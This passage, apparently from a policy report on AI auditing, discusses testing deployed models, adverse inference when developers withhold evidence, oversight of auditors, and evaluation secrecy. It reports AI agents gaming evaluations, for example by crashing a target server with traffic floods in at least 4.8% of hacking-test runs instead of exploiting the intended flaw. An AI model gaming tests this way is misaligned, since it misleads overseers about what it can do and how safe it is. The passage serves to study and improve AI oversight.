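This freedom is compatible with fixing methods in advance because the two protect against different mistakes. Even if an auditor finds it by chance, a conversation in which the model gives working instructions for a weapon demonstrates the danger. A finding of "no danger" depends much more on what the auditor chose to look for. An auditor could therefore register in advance the tests that would support a reassuring conclusion and keep some time for an open search. A developer might reasonably worry that an auditor will search until something looks bad, so a second team should confirm any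 alarming result that depends on a statistic.

### Testing the system that people use

A good result means little if the public gets a different model from the one tested, as happened with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. *Assessments in Education* cites evidence that some schools placed pupils in special-needs programmes so that their scores wouldn't count. An AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest product out of the test.

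MLCommons forbids developers that advertise their AILuminate results from changing the model's weights, safety features or hidden instructions after the test. It can check compliance by technical means and ask developers for regular declarations. The penalties include losing the right to use the benchmark's trademark and, in some cases, a permanent ban, even for an accidental breach. But large companies sit on MLCommons's board, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their chatbots in the first published results. These ties could make it hard for MLCommons to ban one of them.

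Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the system they examined matches the one in use. A simple way would be to run a sample of the test prompts on the public product through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results. The accounts shouldn't reveal who owns them, since a developer that recognised the tester could supply a better version, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in laboratory tests. This check is fairly easy for a chatbot but much harder for a model that only the developer's employees use.

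An accurate result goes out of date when the developer changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Each approval would name the model version, its safety settings, the ways people can access it, and the changes that would require a new review. Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule, but there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI model should require a new review.

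Whether each update requires a new audit will have a big effect on the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000. If every monthly update required a new one, the developer would pay $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year for one product. They suggest basing the frequency of each review on how quickly its subject changes, with automated monitoring of the model's behaviour, a review after each major release, and a deeper assessment of the company once or twice a year.

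A rule that suspended approval after any change to a model could make models less safe, because a developer that found a new jailbreak would have a reason to delay the fix until its next scheduled audit. The rule should allow urgent safety fixes and have the auditor check them afterwards, though developers might then try to label ordinary updates as urgent.

### When a developer withholds evidence

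Developers may withhold unfavourable records from an auditor. At present, a tester who can't see something usually just reports that it was out of scope, which does the developer little harm. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assume the worse explanation when a company refuses access without a good reason, which is known as drawing an adverse inference. They compare this to existing standards for financial auditors.

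Suppose developers' security records range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and an auditor first assumes that anyone who withholds their records is average, at 50. Developers above 50 gain by showing their records. The rest average 25, so the auditor lowers its assumption to 25, and developers above that gain by disclosing too. If the auditor keeps adjusting, eventually only the developers with the worst records have no reason to disclose.

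Real developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse. Privacy law may protect the training data, or export controls may bar a foreign auditor from seeing certain files. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an arbitrator to settle disputes, but arbitration takes longer than a two-week evaluation allows. An auditor also can't hold a refusal against a company if the auditor doesn't know the record exists. To address this, they propose tracking how the company has used its computing power, sampling its logs at random and paying rewards to whistleblowers. Neither arbitration nor these checks help much if the whole audit is voluntary.

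### Checking the tests and the auditors

A test can have loopholes that its writers never noticed. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives rates for the cheating that CAISI found in its own records. In at least 4.8% of runs on an internal hacking test, the model succeeded by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar generic attack, instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about. On two well-known public tests, the rates for each kind of cheating were between 0.1% and 0.3%. The difference suggests that much of the cheating depends on how a task is built, which testers can fix.

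One recommended approach is for testers to use AI tools to help read the records of each run, close loopholes in the tasks, and state clearly what the model may do. These steps do more to stop a model from gaming a test than to stop its developer from doing so. They also take staff time, and a model that finds a new loophole may go undetected until someone reads the record.

A test without loopholes could still fail to predict harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed state which risks they leave out. Testing bodies could check whether their tests predict harm by comparing past results with later incidents, as crash testers did with road deaths. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, they could have checked whether the models involved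 had done worse than others on earlier tests of rule-breaking. Testers should change any test that showed no such difference, or rely on it less.

Incident reports can also mislead, because a careful developer notices a larger share of its incidents. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents and detects 90% of them, while another has 60 and detects 30%. The first reports 36 and the second reports 18, so the second looks twice as safe despite having more incidents. Testers would need to know how well each developer monitors its models before they could use the numbers, and the comparison might still take years. To assess the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, they would have to study near misses.

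Changing who pays auditors reduces their reason to be lenient, but their work still needs checking. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. One of its methods would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would make leniency riskier.

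How much repeat audits deter leniency depends on the penalty. If an oversight body repeats one audit in ten and always spots a lenient one, an auditor who softens a report to keep a client worth $1 million faces a 10% chance of being caught. Only the prospect of losing more than $10 million would then deter the auditor. Losing accreditation might cost a large firm that much, but a small nonprofit may not have that much to lose. Repeating a tenth of the audits would also add about 10% to the total cost of auditing and take up the time of scarce specialists.

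The oversight body could itself become too friendly with the industry. Brundage and colleagues would reserve a large share of its board seats for people from outside both AI companies and audit firms, and let several governments appoint and remove members. That might make the body harder for any one group to control, but also slower to reach agreement.

### Secrecy, comparability and time to plan

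Several of these remedies conflict. For example, other researchers can't repeat a secret test. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should share enough information for people to understand and trust their results. The institute also accepts "selective disclosure", in which evaluators hold back dangerous material and anything that would help developers train for the test.

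A testing body could publish the purpose, method and pass mark, keep the current questions secret, and release questions when it retires them. A second team could repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. Questions about biological weapons might have to stay secret even after retirement, because they and their answers can contain dangerous information.

Developers also deserve a fair chance to challenge a bad result. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's grader is deliberately designed to err on the side of calling answers unsafe. They note that most grades compare a chatbot with a reference system marked by the same grader, which largely cancels out the error. But the "Excellent" grade uses an absolute threshold, so the error remains. If the grader wrongly marked one safe answer in 200 as unsafe, a perfectly safe chatbot would be marked 0.5% unsafe and miss the top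 grade. Its developer couldn't find the cause, because the grader is secret. An independent reviewer with access to the grader could settle such complaints without revealing it to the developer.

When evaluators choose their own methods, their results are harder to compare. If one team finds a dangerous ability in one model and another team, using other methods, finds nothing in a second model, the difference may come from the teams rather than the models. Partly for this reason, Hamin and Edelman want each benchmark to have standard rules about which tools a model may use. The international network, in its guidance, also asks evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes. Evaluators could run a small common set of tests on every model and choose how to spend the rest of their time. Developers will tailor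 their models to the common tests, so evaluators should be more suspicious of a model that does well only on those.

Frequent changes to a test make it harder to game, but they can also discourage long research projects. Suppose a project on model internals takes three years, and each year there is a 30% chance that the standard will change so that the project's results no longer count. The chance that they still count when the project is finished is 0.7³, or about 34%. If the yearly chance of such a change is 10%, this rises to 73%. When the yearly chance is 30%, a developer will prefer projects it can finish in a few months, regardless of their value.

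A standard can also change without anyone rewriting it. AILuminate's reference system comes from the two best-scoring chatbots among smaller models whose weights are relatively open. If the reference gives 2% unsafe answers, a chatbot with 1.8% earns a "Good", but the same chatbot drops to "Fair" if better open models bring the reference down to 1%. This keeps pressure on developers to improve, but they can't know what score they will need in two years.

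Brundage and colleagues recommend durable goals and evolving practices. A testing body could change its questions without warning but give two or three years' notice before it drops a subject or stops accepting a kind of evidence. It could also agree to judge a long project by the rules in force when the project began, unless someone has since shown that the project's method doesn't work. Giving notice of a new subject would also limit reallocation, though in an emergency the testing body would have to act faster and accept some reallocation.
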